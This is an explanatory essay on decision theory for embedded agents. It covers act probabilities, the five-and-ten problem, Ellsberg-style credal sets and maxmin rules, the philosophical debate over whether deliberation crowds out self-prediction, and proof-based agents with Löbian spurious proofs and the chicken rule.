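# Infra-Bayesian agents and complete uncertainty over one's own action

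## How a belief about your own action can make itself true

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose. In the standard version, the agent represents its beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as utilities (higher numbers for outcomes it likes better). It combines the two to score each action and picks the one with the highest score. In infra-Bayesianism, a variant that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, the agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it rates each action by the worst result the set allows.

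The difference matters a good deal for an agent's belief about what it is about to do. Most models don't cover this belief. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, starts with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game and needs to model only the game. An agent inside its world is part of what it has to model. Its own next action is a fact about that world, and nothing obvious stops it from assigning that fact a probability, as it would to rain tomorrow. This probability is the agent's act probability, and it can help produce a bad choice that the agent then never has reason to regret.

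### Expected utility and conditional probability

The usual score for an action A is its expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in, takes the utility of the outcome that A would have in each, weights it by the probability of the state, and adds up:

EU(A) = U(O₁)·P(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·P(Sₙ)

Here Oᵢ is the outcome of A in state Sᵢ. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how careless use of this formula goes wrong. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she passes, she gets utility 5 without studying and 1 with it; if she fails, she gets −2 without studying and −8 with it. If she uses the same probability of passing for both actions, not studying has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is. This reasoning is silly, because studying makes her more likely to pass.

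One repair is to let the probabilities vary with the action by using P(S | A), the probability of S given A. If the student gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, studying scores 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. The general rule, evidential decision theory (EDT), is to choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Its classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

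EU(A) = U(O₁)·P(S₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ)·P(Sₙ | A)

An agent that follows EDT treats its own action as evidence, so an action can look bad to it purely because of what taking it would indicate. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from 1960, illustrates this. A transparent box contains £1,000, and a closed box contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. Last night a very good predictor put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. An agent who is 95% confident in the prediction expects £950,000 from taking the closed box alone and £51,000 from taking both. Under EDT it therefore leaves the visible £1,000 behind, even though nothing it does now can change what the closed box contains. Followers of causal decision theory, the main rival to EDT, instead consider what would happen if they were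 to take each action, and they take both boxes. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing.

Everything in the EDT formula rests on the conditional probabilities, and the standard definition of those is a ratio:

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0

Hajek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* gives the definition of conditional probability as P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0. If the agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) and P(S and A) are both 0. The ratio is then 0/0, so the EDT score of A is undefined.

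Some philosophers and mathematicians, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, have treated conditional probability as basic, so that P(S | A) can have a value even when P(A) is zero. This avoids the division by zero, but it doesn't help the agent much. Only the equation P(S and A) = P(S | A) × P(A) links the conditional belief to the agent's other beliefs. When P(A) = 0, the equation becomes 0 = P(S | A) × 0, which holds for any value of P(S | A), so the agent's other probabilities don't constrain its conditional belief.

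### Five dollars or ten

The simplest example is an agent that cares only about money and chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. But suppose it is certain that it will take the five. It scores the five at 5. Because it gives taking the ten probability zero, the ten's score is undefined or, if the agent takes conditional probability as basic, can be anything. Suppose the agent believes that it would end up with nothing if it took the ten. This belief is absurd, but it is consistent with the agent's other probabilities. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, which makes its original belief true.

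Such a belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy: a belief that an action is unlikely, or bad, which makes the agent avoid the action and so never meets the evidence that would correct it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general pattern in much the same way. A wrong estimate marks an action as poor, the agent stays away from it, and staying away can remove the feedback that would have exposed the estimate. (They also show that an agent which searches for proofs about its own behaviour can fall into a stricter version of the trap, where the damaging conditional is something it can prove.)

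The problem also arises when an agent is almost certain of its action. Suppose two agents each assign probability 0.999 to taking the five and receiving $5. The first assigns the remaining 0.001 to taking the ten and receiving $10, while the second assigns it to taking the ten and receiving nothing. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, so their forecasts are hard to tell apart. Conditional on taking the ten, however, the first agent expects $10 and the second expects $0. Both expectations are well defined because taking the ten has nonzero probability, so the first agent takes the ten and the second takes the five.

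The first agent, whose view of money is sensible, takes the ten, though it had given this a probability of one in a thousand. The second agent takes the five, as it predicted. The agent with the absurd belief therefore forecasts its own behaviour better than the sensible one does.

An ordinary false belief can also discourage testing. Someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad stays away and never finds out. Learning theory has remedies for that. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and one standard algorithm scores each option by an optimistic estimate of its payoff. Kosoy (2024) explains in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that either the optimism is justified or the learner gets information that lets it revise the estimate. But this remedy needs many rounds and estimates that do not depend on how likely the learner thinks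 it is to pick each option. The agent with the two bills may have only one round, and its case also differs from an ordinary false belief because the half of its belief about its own behaviour is true.

In a simple case, a designer can write in the correct conditional by hand, such as that taking a ten-dollar bill yields ten dollars. It is harder to find a rule that gives sensible conditionals in general, including for actions whose effects the designer has not worked out. If the agent assigns an action probability zero, its other probabilities don't determine what would follow from it. If the probability is small but positive, they do, but the answer depends entirely on what the agent believes about the rare circumstances in which it would take that action, and those circumstances may be strange.

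### Belief as a set of distributions

So far the agent has assigned exactly one probability to each event, including its own action. There is an older reason, unrelated to self-prediction, to doubt that a rational agent must do this.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable uncertainty from unmeasurable uncertainty. Here, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty that no single probability expresses. The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Urn I contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Urn II also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but you don't know how many of each. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and you can bet on the colour of either, with a winning bet paying $100.

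Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn I than on urn II. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018), a survey of the literature that grew out of the example, reports that later experiments confirmed this tendency. No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. Let p be your probability that the ball from urn II is red. If you prefer to bet on red from urn I, then p < 0.5. If you also prefer to bet on black from urn I, then 1 − p < 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 < 1, which is a contradiction.

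Being unsure what p is does not justify the preference. If you think every composition of urn II, from 0 red balls to 100, is equally likely, averaging over them gives red a probability of one half, the same as for urn I, and the preference disappears again. A Bayesian who assigns probabilities to the possible compositions always ends up with a single number for the next draw, so she must call the common preference a mistake. Ellsberg disagreed, arguing that people who choose this way do so deliberately and consistently, and that a simple rule describes their choices.

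The natural alternative is to represent belief by all the distributions that have not been ruled out. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. For a single draw from urn II, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for red. Complete ignorance corresponds to the interval from 0 to 1. Someone who learns that urn II contains at most 25 red balls can shrink the interval to 0 to 0.25. A standard Bayesian belief is the special case in which the interval is a single point.

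The agent then needs a way to choose. The worst-case rule is to maximize the minimum expected utility:

choose the action a that maximizes min over P in C of E_P[U(a)]

C is the credal set and E_P[U(a)] is the expected utility of a under the distribution P. We can assume that C is closed and convex, because adding the boundary and all the weighted averages to a set never changes its worst case. This is because the expected utility of an average of distributions is the average of their expected utilities.

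Suppose you learn that urn II contains between 40 and 60 red balls, and that tickets on either colour cost $45 each. Suppose also that utility equals money. The table gives the expected gain at the two ends of the interval, which is enough because the gain changes linearly between them.

| Choice | If P(red) = 0.4 | If P(red) = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a red ticket | −5 | +15 | −5 |
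| Buy a black ticket | +15 | −5 | −5 |
| Buy both tickets | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Let a fair coin pick one ticket | +5 | +5 | +5 |

A Bayesian who assigns probability one half to each color would buy either ticket alone, for an expected gain of $5. Under the worst-case rule, you refuse each ticket alone but buy the pair. The rule judges each action by its own worst case, and the worst distribution for the red ticket is the best one for the black ticket, so no single pessimistic distribution explains all your choices. The last row shows that a random choice between the two tickets beats either ticket alone. This never happens to a Bayesian, for whom some definite choice is always at least as good as a coin toss.

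Mathematically, this is a game against an opponent who picks the probability distribution after seeing your choice. The game represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it, and Kosoy notes that the opponent need not exist.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this cautious rule its first axiomatic foundation. They imposed conditions on how an agent ranks acts. Most are routine, such as consistency and continuity, but two are distinctive. First, mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same guaranteed prospect must not change which of them the agent prefers. Second, if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it must find a mixture of them at least as good as either, which is the taste for hedging shown in the table. They proved that an agent meets all the conditions exactly when it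 ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed convex set. This set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

This does not answer every complaint, including a well-known one that Hill discusses. If you know nothing about urn II and your set is the full interval from 0 to 1, your worst-case chance of winning a bet on red from urn II is zero, so you would rather bet on an urn that you know contains one winning ball among a hundred. That seems too cautious. You can avoid this by using a narrower interval, but then something other than your evidence has set its limits, and it becomes hard to say whether the set describes what you believe or how much uncertainty you are willing to bear. Some rival rules also give weight to the best case. Under others, you prefer one act to another only when it is better under every distribution in the set, which leaves many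 pairs of acts unranked and is awkward for an agent that has to do something.

The complaint about width bears on act probabilities, because an agent with no settled view of what it will do would have the widest possible interval. In the example of the two bills, the agent could hold the credal set generated by two distributions instead of a single distribution. In one it certainly takes the five and receives $5, and in the other it certainly takes the ten and receives $10. The set also contains every weighted average of the two, so it includes every act probability from 0 to 1. This is complete uncertainty over one's action, which means that for every available action, the set includes a distribution that gives it probability 1.

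There is now always some distribution in the set that gives a definite expectation for taking the ten. But the set still includes the distribution that is certain of the five, and conditioning it on taking the ten still gives 0/0, so the worst-case rule is undefined in the same place as the Bayesian's formula. The set may also still include a distribution on which the ten-dollar bill pays nothing. This leaves open whether an agent must have a probability for what it is about to do and, if it has a set of probabilities instead, how it should update that set on its own action without running into the same problem.

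## Philosophers on whether a deliberating agent has probabilities for its own acts, from 1965

Whether an agent needs a probability for its own act depends partly on what kind of thing an act is, and decision theorists have two standard answers. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) illustrates them with someone who finds a bush of what are probably blueberries but might be poisonous tutsan berries. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, eating a berry is a function that maps the state in which the bush bears blueberries to a pleasant outcome and the state in which it bears tutsan berries to an unpleasant one. The agent has probabilities for the states but not for the function, since a function can't be true or false. In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, from 1965, the act is the proposition that the agent eats a berry, and to choose the act is to make the proposition true. Acts therefore have probabilities,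 as other propositions do.

Jeffrey did this on purpose. He took the agent to be part of nature and its acts to be ingredients of nature's states, much as Demski and Garrabrant do with their embedded agents. Savage's separation of acts from states is still standard in economics, but Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that evidential and causal decision theorists both depart from it and allow acts to have probabilities. An act can then be evidence about the world, as Newcomb's problem requires.

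Another of Schwarz's examples shows a drawback. Someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. You can't choose to close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. Suppose you still give a probability of 0.019 to closing them by accident and 0.001 to closing them on purpose, and that the reward and the punishment are worth +10 and −10. Conditional on closing your eyes, your expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, against 0 for keeping them open. The formula now recommends closing your eyes, though you would be punished for choosing to do so. Schwarz thinks the problem is that "closing your eyes" is not a specific enough description of what you would be choosing. The agent with the two bills went wrong for the same reason, except that here the odd circumstances in which you would do an unlikely thing make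 it look good instead of bad.

### The crowding-out thesis

A drastic remedy is to deny that an agent has any probability for an act while it is still deciding whether to do it. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn had defended a similar view in 1977. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes it from a milder and much more widely accepted claim, shared by Jeffrey, that an agent who is still choosing can't be certain what it will do. The crowding-out thesis rules out every act probability, including 0.5, but only for the agent's own present options. Onlookers may assign probabilities to what the agent will do, and Levi lets the agent assign them to its own later choices.

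Part of the thesis's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "uncertain". If you are uncertain whether a novel is a translation, your uncertainty is epistemic, because there is a fact you don't know. If you are uncertain whether you will read it because you haven't made up your mind, your uncertainty is agentive. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking whether you will lose a game from asking whether to lose it. If probability measures only epistemic uncertainty, it doesn't apply to an act you haven't decided on.

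The line is hard to find in practice, though. Suppose someone is considering a year's gym membership, which pays off only if she goes twice a week. She can treat her attendance as up to her and buy the membership, or she can look at how often new members give up and pay by the visit instead. She may have no way of telling which attitude fits her case.

### Betting on your own act

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent doesn't use the probabilities of its acts to choose among them. It ranks the acts by what it expects to follow from each and how much it would like that, so nobody could recover those probabilities from its choices. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), calls this one of the most interesting arguments for the thesis, though he rejects it.

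This view is partly right. The two agents each gave taking the ten-dollar bill a probability of 0.001 but chose differently, so that probability did not determine their choices. Removing it would not by itself fix the agent that took the five, because that agent could still hold its absurd belief about what the ten is worth.

Spohn's other argument concerns bets. A bet on A has a price C and pays a stake S if A happens. If an agent is as willing to buy the bet as to sell it, the ratio C/S is its betting rate for A, and a long tradition identifies this rate with its probability for A. For an event like rain, and for modest sums, whether the agent will buy a bet depends only on this ratio. Someone who thinks rain 70% likely will pay $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if it rains, or $4 for one that pays $6, because each ticket costs two-thirds of its stake, which is less than 70%.

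Rabinowicz uses the same two tickets to show what goes wrong when the bet is on the agent's own act. Suppose act A is worth $6 to the agent and act B is worth $10, and someone offers a ticket on A.

| What the agent does | Ticket pays $15, costs $10 | Ticket pays $6, costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the ticket, do B | 10 | 10 |
| Buy the ticket, do A | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Buy the ticket, do B | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

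The agent buys the larger ticket and does A, but it refuses the smaller one and does B, although the ratio is two-thirds for both. It cares only whether the net gain exceeds $4, the amount by which A falls short of B. So it has no betting rate for A, and if probabilities are betting rates, it has no probability for A either.

As stated, this argument assumes that an agent which buys the ticket is sure it will then do A, and a defender of the thesis can't assume that. Rabinowicz therefore gives a better version, in which the agent thinks A unlikely before any offer but, once it sees the larger ticket, expects to buy it and do A. A bet should measure a belief the agent already had, and here the offer changes the belief.

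This version of the argument may also rule out probabilities for future acts, since a bet today on what you will eat next Tuesday changes what you are likely to eat then. To keep those probabilities, one can imagine an agent that forgets each bet as soon as it makes it, so the bet can't influence the later choice. This doesn't help with a present act, because the agent has no time to forget the bet.

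Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but denies that it therefore has no probabilities for them. Hájek makes the same point with an event that nobody chooses. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he held a bet paying a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake in a panic and his confidence would drop. Nobody would conclude that he had no view about his sleep before the bet interfered with it. This seems decisive. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure act probabilities. To show that there are no such probabilities, it needs the further premise that whatever bets can't measure doesn't exist.

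### Levi's argument from what counts as an option

Levi uses bets more ambitiously. Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills can also buy a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the ten. It now has four options, since it can take either bill with or without the ticket. At any price below $1, its best option is to buy the ticket and take the ten. At exactly $1, this option is still worth $10, the same as taking the ten without the ticket and more than taking the five. So the agent will pay up to $1 for the ticket, which gives it a betting rate of 1 for taking the ten. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will take the ten.

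Levi adds that an agent can choose only among acts that it regards as serious possibilities. An agent certain of taking the ten no longer has the five as an option, so the rule "choose the best option" excludes nothing. The same would happen in every choice, which would make principles of rational choice empty. Levi gives up act probabilities to avoid this. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he grants that an agent can hold probabilities for its options without contradicting itself, provided it never uses them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless.

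Levi's view oddly implies that an agent caught in the self-fulfilling prophecy isn't choosing badly. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the ten is not one of its options, so it has no choice to make. This redescribes the problem without solving it.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent willing to do two things together may not be willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent might like the combination of ticket and ten without trusting the ticket on its own. Levi replies that the combination is itself one of the agent's options, so there is no room for such doubts, and that an agent considering the ticket on its own is no longer deliberating about the bills. He has a point about the set-up, but an agent that pays a full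 dollar because it can make the ticket win is showing what it controls. The sleeping example already settles whether the payment also shows a belief.

Hájek questions other steps in Levi's argument. He argues that a rational agent may doubt its own rationality, and that even an agent sure of choosing the best option may not have worked out which one that is. Until it has, it can't rule out the inferior ones. This second objection looks like the most damaging, since Levi's thesis is about deliberation and an agent that saw the best option at once would have no need to deliberate. Hájek also questions what Levi means by an option, since a diner who is certain of ordering the red wine is still able to order the white.

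The ban on act probabilities has a further cost, which is that it spreads. If the agent thinks an event E is correlated with its act A, the probability calculus gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 95% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that gives a probability of 0.32 to the closed box containing the million is then committed to a probability of (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.3 for taking only the closed box. To avoid having a probability for its own choice, the agent must also have none for the contents of the box. Levi accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Hájek thinks such consequences count against the thesis that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts. If his wife will worry exactly when he goes to Iraq on holiday, the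 thesis implies that he cannot have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing a destination.

Rabinowicz notes that evidential decision theory could still be used under the ban on probabilities for one's own acts. The agent could keep conditional probabilities for outcomes given acts and have none for the acts. But like taking conditional probability as basic, this doesn't remove the absurd belief about the ten-dollar bill.

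### What an act probability might be for

Spohn claims that act probabilities have no use, but Rabinowicz suggests a modest one. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to options it is unlikely to choose. This is reasonable, but it can also make the agent's low probability for an option self-fulfilling. If a good option looks poor at first glance, the agent gives it a low probability, doesn't examine it, and so never discovers that it is good.

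A stronger case for act probabilities comes from choices in which the agent's leanings are evidence. In a well-known story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death's appointment book lists the city, Damascus or Aleppo, where a man is very reliably predicted to be tomorrow. Death will wait there, and the man will die if he is there too. With a near-perfect predictor, his probability that Death will be in Aleppo is roughly his probability of going there, so he has reason to stay in Damascus if that probability is above one half and to leave if it is below. Brian Skyrms modeled this kind of feedback with an agent who revises its act probabilities, recalculates expected utilities, and repeats. In such a model the man can settle at a probability of one half. Deliberation here consists largely of changes in act probabilities, so it can hardly exclude them.

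Spohn told Rabinowicz that this turns decision theory into a theory of how people deliberate, which it was never meant to be. That reply defends Spohn's claim about the final comparison of acts, and James Joyce supports him on that point, although Joyce defends act probabilities and treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief. Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". In the Damascus case, the probability of the act matters as evidence about where Death is.

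Joyce's principle is sound, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaving the ten-dollar bill, because that agent reasons from its absurd belief about the payoff, not from the low probability of the act.

### Gaps and transparency

Hájek also objects that the crowding-out thesis makes an agent's probabilities for her own acts disappear and return without new evidence. Someone may think on Monday that she is 50% likely to order red wine on Friday. According to the thesis, she loses that probability when she opens the menu on Friday and starts to deliberate, and she has one again once she has decided. She also knows more about her own inclinations than the waiter does, so it is strange that the waiter may have a probability for her order and she may not.

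The replies shifted the question from whether a deliberating agent has a probability for its own act to how it arrives at one. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova presents the thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent can't rationally take into account evidence of what it is likely to do. She complains that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the thesis.

Liu and Price (2019) answer him at more length in *Heart of DARCness*. They first argue that gaps in belief are ordinary. Suppose a detective was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, but has just learned something important and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% sure, and she has no new figure yet. Anything that takes time to update has such gaps, and deciding is a way of updating one's view of what one will do.

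Liu and Price's other argument draws on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. In the same way, when the owner of a guest house asks at breakfast whether you will have toast, you consider the toast. Deciding is how you learn what you will do. Deliberation excludes finding the answer by studying yourself as you would study another guest. Liu and Price consider this the true core of the thesis, and they argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that Joyce accepts it too, in different words.

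They concede that the thesis fails if "credence" or "agent" is used more loosely, as when you keep a record of Monday's 50% or carry a phone that predicts your breakfast. They also describe two imaginary devices that move left or right at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has to unplug and toss its whole processor, so it can't estimate anything during the toss. Whether an artificial agent has probabilities for its acts while it chooses therefore depends partly on how it was built. Transparency gives a reason not to choose on the basis of self-prediction, but it doesn't show that an agent with a separate forecasting component is impossible, or that such an agent is safe from its own forecasts.

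### A set in place of a number

The positions above give an agent either a single probability for each of its acts or none. A credal set offers something in between, and complete uncertainty over one's action is its extreme case. Levi considered credal sets, and his own decision rule uses them. But in his 2007 statement of the thesis, the set of permissible distributions over the agent's options "should be empty". He holds that an agent may have credences about its acts, determinate or indeterminate, but that they do nothing for its deliberation. An empty set is nearly the opposite of complete uncertainty, which allows every distribution, and it leaves the worst-case rule with no distributions to search.

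Hájek briefly comes close to this idea. If you are 90% sure that you will go somewhere on holiday, your probability of going to Italy can't exceed 0.9, so at worst it is an interval from 0 to 0.9. He uses this to argue that the supposed gap isn't a gap.

Rabinowicz uses the full interval from 0 to 1 and the worst-case rule, but he applies them to someone else's choice. He wants a bet that reveals the agent's probability for an act without changing it, so he has the agent commit to a ticket on the act before it learns whether the bookmaker will make it buy or sell. The full interval represents the agent's uncertainty about whether it will have to buy. Suppose its probability for the act is 0.3 and the ticket pays $10 if it performs the act. At a price of $3, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero, so it accepts. At $4, buying has an expected value of −$1, so it refuses under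 the worst-case rule. It accepts only at $3, which reveals the probability of 0.3. Infra-Bayesians would instead put the complete uncertainty on the agent's own act, for which Rabinowicz's agent has a sharp probability.

None of these works by Rabinowicz, Levi, Hájek, or Liu and Price defends complete uncertainty over one's own action, or asks whether the objections to a single act probability also apply to it. Some of those objections do apply. The betting argument assumes a unique fair price, and Rabinowicz explicitly sets aside agents whose highest buying price is below their lowest selling price. An agent with the full interval from 0 to 1 is one of these. If it applies the worst-case rule to a $1 ticket on its act, it will buy only for nothing and sell only for $1, so it has no betting rate. Yet if it can take the ten-dollar bill as part of the same decision, it will pay 99 cents for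 a ticket on taking it, so bets are as poor a measure of the interval as they are of a single probability.

Levi's argument from options has a similar result. Complete uncertainty keeps every act a serious possibility, as Levi wants. But if his calculation with the $1 ticket measured belief, the lowest probability of taking the ten would rise to 1, reducing the interval to a point. Someone who keeps the full set of probabilities therefore has to answer, as Rabinowicz and Hájek do, that credences are not betting rates.

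Spohn's complaint is harder to answer. If a single probability for an act is useless, a range containing every such probability seems even more so, unless the range serves a purpose that no single number does. Infra-Bayesians say it does, because it leaves the agent a distribution to condition on for every act. This would meet Levi's own demand that credences help in working out expected values.

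Hájek's point about vanishing credences also applies to complete uncertainty. A diner who has ordered red on two evenings out of three has some evidence about tonight. To be completely uncertain about her order, she must widen her belief from about two-thirds to the whole interval from 0 to 1 when she opens the menu, though she has learned nothing that casts doubt on the record. Transparency might justify this, if a deliberating agent should set aside its record as evidence about its present choice. She could instead keep the two-thirds for forecasting and use the full interval only for choosing, but then she would have two states of belief about the same order.

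## Proof-based agents, forced exploration and the cosmic ray problem, 2010 to 2018

While philosophers argued about whether a deliberating agent can assign a probability to its own act, researchers around the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, were trying to write such an agent as a computer program. They couldn't rule out self-prediction, because a program that can read its own source code can often work out what it will do. Their early agents used no probabilities and chose actions by proving theorems about themselves.

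Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world that is itself a program. It calls a smaller program, the agent, and returns a utility that depends on the agent's output. The agent has the source code of both. It goes through formal proofs up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form

agent() = A implies world() = U

and then outputs the A that it found paired with the highest U. In Newcomb's problem the useful theorems are easy to prove. By substituting each possible output into the world's code, the agent proves that taking only the closed box implies a utility of 1,000,000 and that taking both implies 1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

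The word "implies" causes a problem, because in formal logic "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. The agent outputs only one action, so every theorem about another action starts from a false premise, and its conclusion could be anything. Slepnev argued that this would do no harm. If the agent could refute the premise that it takes some action, it could prove that the action leads to any utility, including an enormous one. It would then take the action, and the axioms of arithmetic would have led to a false theorem. This argument is nearly right, but it assumes that the agent finds the theorems that assign an action high utility as well as those that assign it low utility.

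### How an agent proves that the ten is worth nothing

The trouble comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb showed that if such a system can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in the system", then it can prove P. So the system can prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway, even though □P → P just means that if the system proves P, then P is true. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

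In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, describes a program that looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof. Otherwise it tries the same with 2, then with 3, and finally returns 0. Let P be "the program returns 1" and □P be "P has a proof within the length the program searches". The formal system can prove □P → P from the source code. By Löb's theorem it then proves P, so the program returns 1, even though nothing outside the program favours 1.

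Demski and Garrabrant build the choice between the two bills in the same way. The agent gets 5 if it takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. It searches for a proof that "if I take the five, I get x" and "if I take the ten, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The ten is worth more, so one would expect the search to fail. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

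1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search reaches it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half has a false premise, which makes it true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning needs only logic and the two source codes, so the formal system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
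4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof. In the earlier versions of the choice, the agent that took the five had an absurd belief about what a ten-dollar bill was worth. Here, the statement the agent proves, "If I take the ten, I get 0", is true, but only because the agent takes the five.

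Demski and Garrabrant admit that the set-up is slightly rigged, because a proof can only ever lead the agent to the five. A fairer agent would search the shortest proofs first, accept whichever pair of theorems it found first, and take the better action according to that pair. It would take the ten in this simple universe, but Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows that searching short proofs first does not always prevent the error. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that agents choose a whole policy instead of a single act.) Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In his example, the universe runs a long and pointless calculation before it pays out the 10. The spurious proof can be much shorter than a natural proof that the better action pays 10, because the natural proof has to follow the calculation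 to the end, while the spurious one relies on the agent never reaching it. If the calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right choice, but the reasoning is still unsound.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs can lead it to take the five instead of the ten. The agent looks for a separate theorem about each action and stops at the first one it finds. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the five. Then it is provable that it doesn't take the ten, and so it is provable that taking the ten yields 0. To conclude that the agent takes the five, it must also be provable that the agent will find this theorem before it finds "taking the ten yields 10". An agent that knows its search order can prove this, and Löb's theorem then implies that it takes the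 five. The argument fails if the agent knows nothing about the order.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to add a step at the start of the program, before the agent looks for any theorem about payoffs. For each action, the agent tries to prove that it will not take that action. If it finds a proof, it takes that action at once. People on LessWrong named this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

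An agent never has to act on this seemingly reckless rule if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If the system proved "I will not take the ten", the agent would take the ten and make the statement false, so a sound system has no such proof. It also can't prove that taking the ten yields 0. From the universe's source code, it can prove that taking the ten yields 10. If it could prove both, it could conclude that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it can't prove. Step 1 of the Löb argument therefore fails, because a proof of P would trigger the rule and make the agent take the ten instead of the five.

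Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the rule to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, another program could run it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. This method is called diagonalization, and the agent applies it to its own reasoning when it takes an action because its beliefs imply that it will not.

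An agent can't finish checking every possible proof, so the simplest version of the rule gives it a hypothetical oracle that immediately determines whether a statement is provable. Nesov also describes a version without an oracle. Suppose the natural proofs about payoffs have length at most L. If two conflicting theorems about the same action each have a proof no longer than L, they can be combined into a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't take that action. The agent therefore only needs to check proofs up to about that length first. However, the designer has to know L, and a reader pointed out that extending the check changes the agent's code, which might lengthen the proofs about it. Nesov conceded that this could happen.

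He also noticed that an agent needs to be unable to prove what it will do, but still able to prove what will follow from each possible action. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other" can reach mutual cooperation, though neither can prove that it will cooperate itself.

Benson-Tilsen proved that agents in his class need the chicken rule or something equivalent. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs in some order, and the result depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tests first. If it starts with 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, it takes the five. Only starting with the highest conceivable payoff for every action guarantees that the agent takes the best available action whatever the payoffs are. If the agent could then prove that it won't take some action, it would credit that action with the highest payoff and take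 it. This optimism therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, without a separate step. The "modal" agents that researchers studied with provability logic, a simple algebra of □, are optimistic in the same way. Such an agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Infra-Bayesian agents later used a similar device, assigning the best possible utility to something that a hypothesis excludes.

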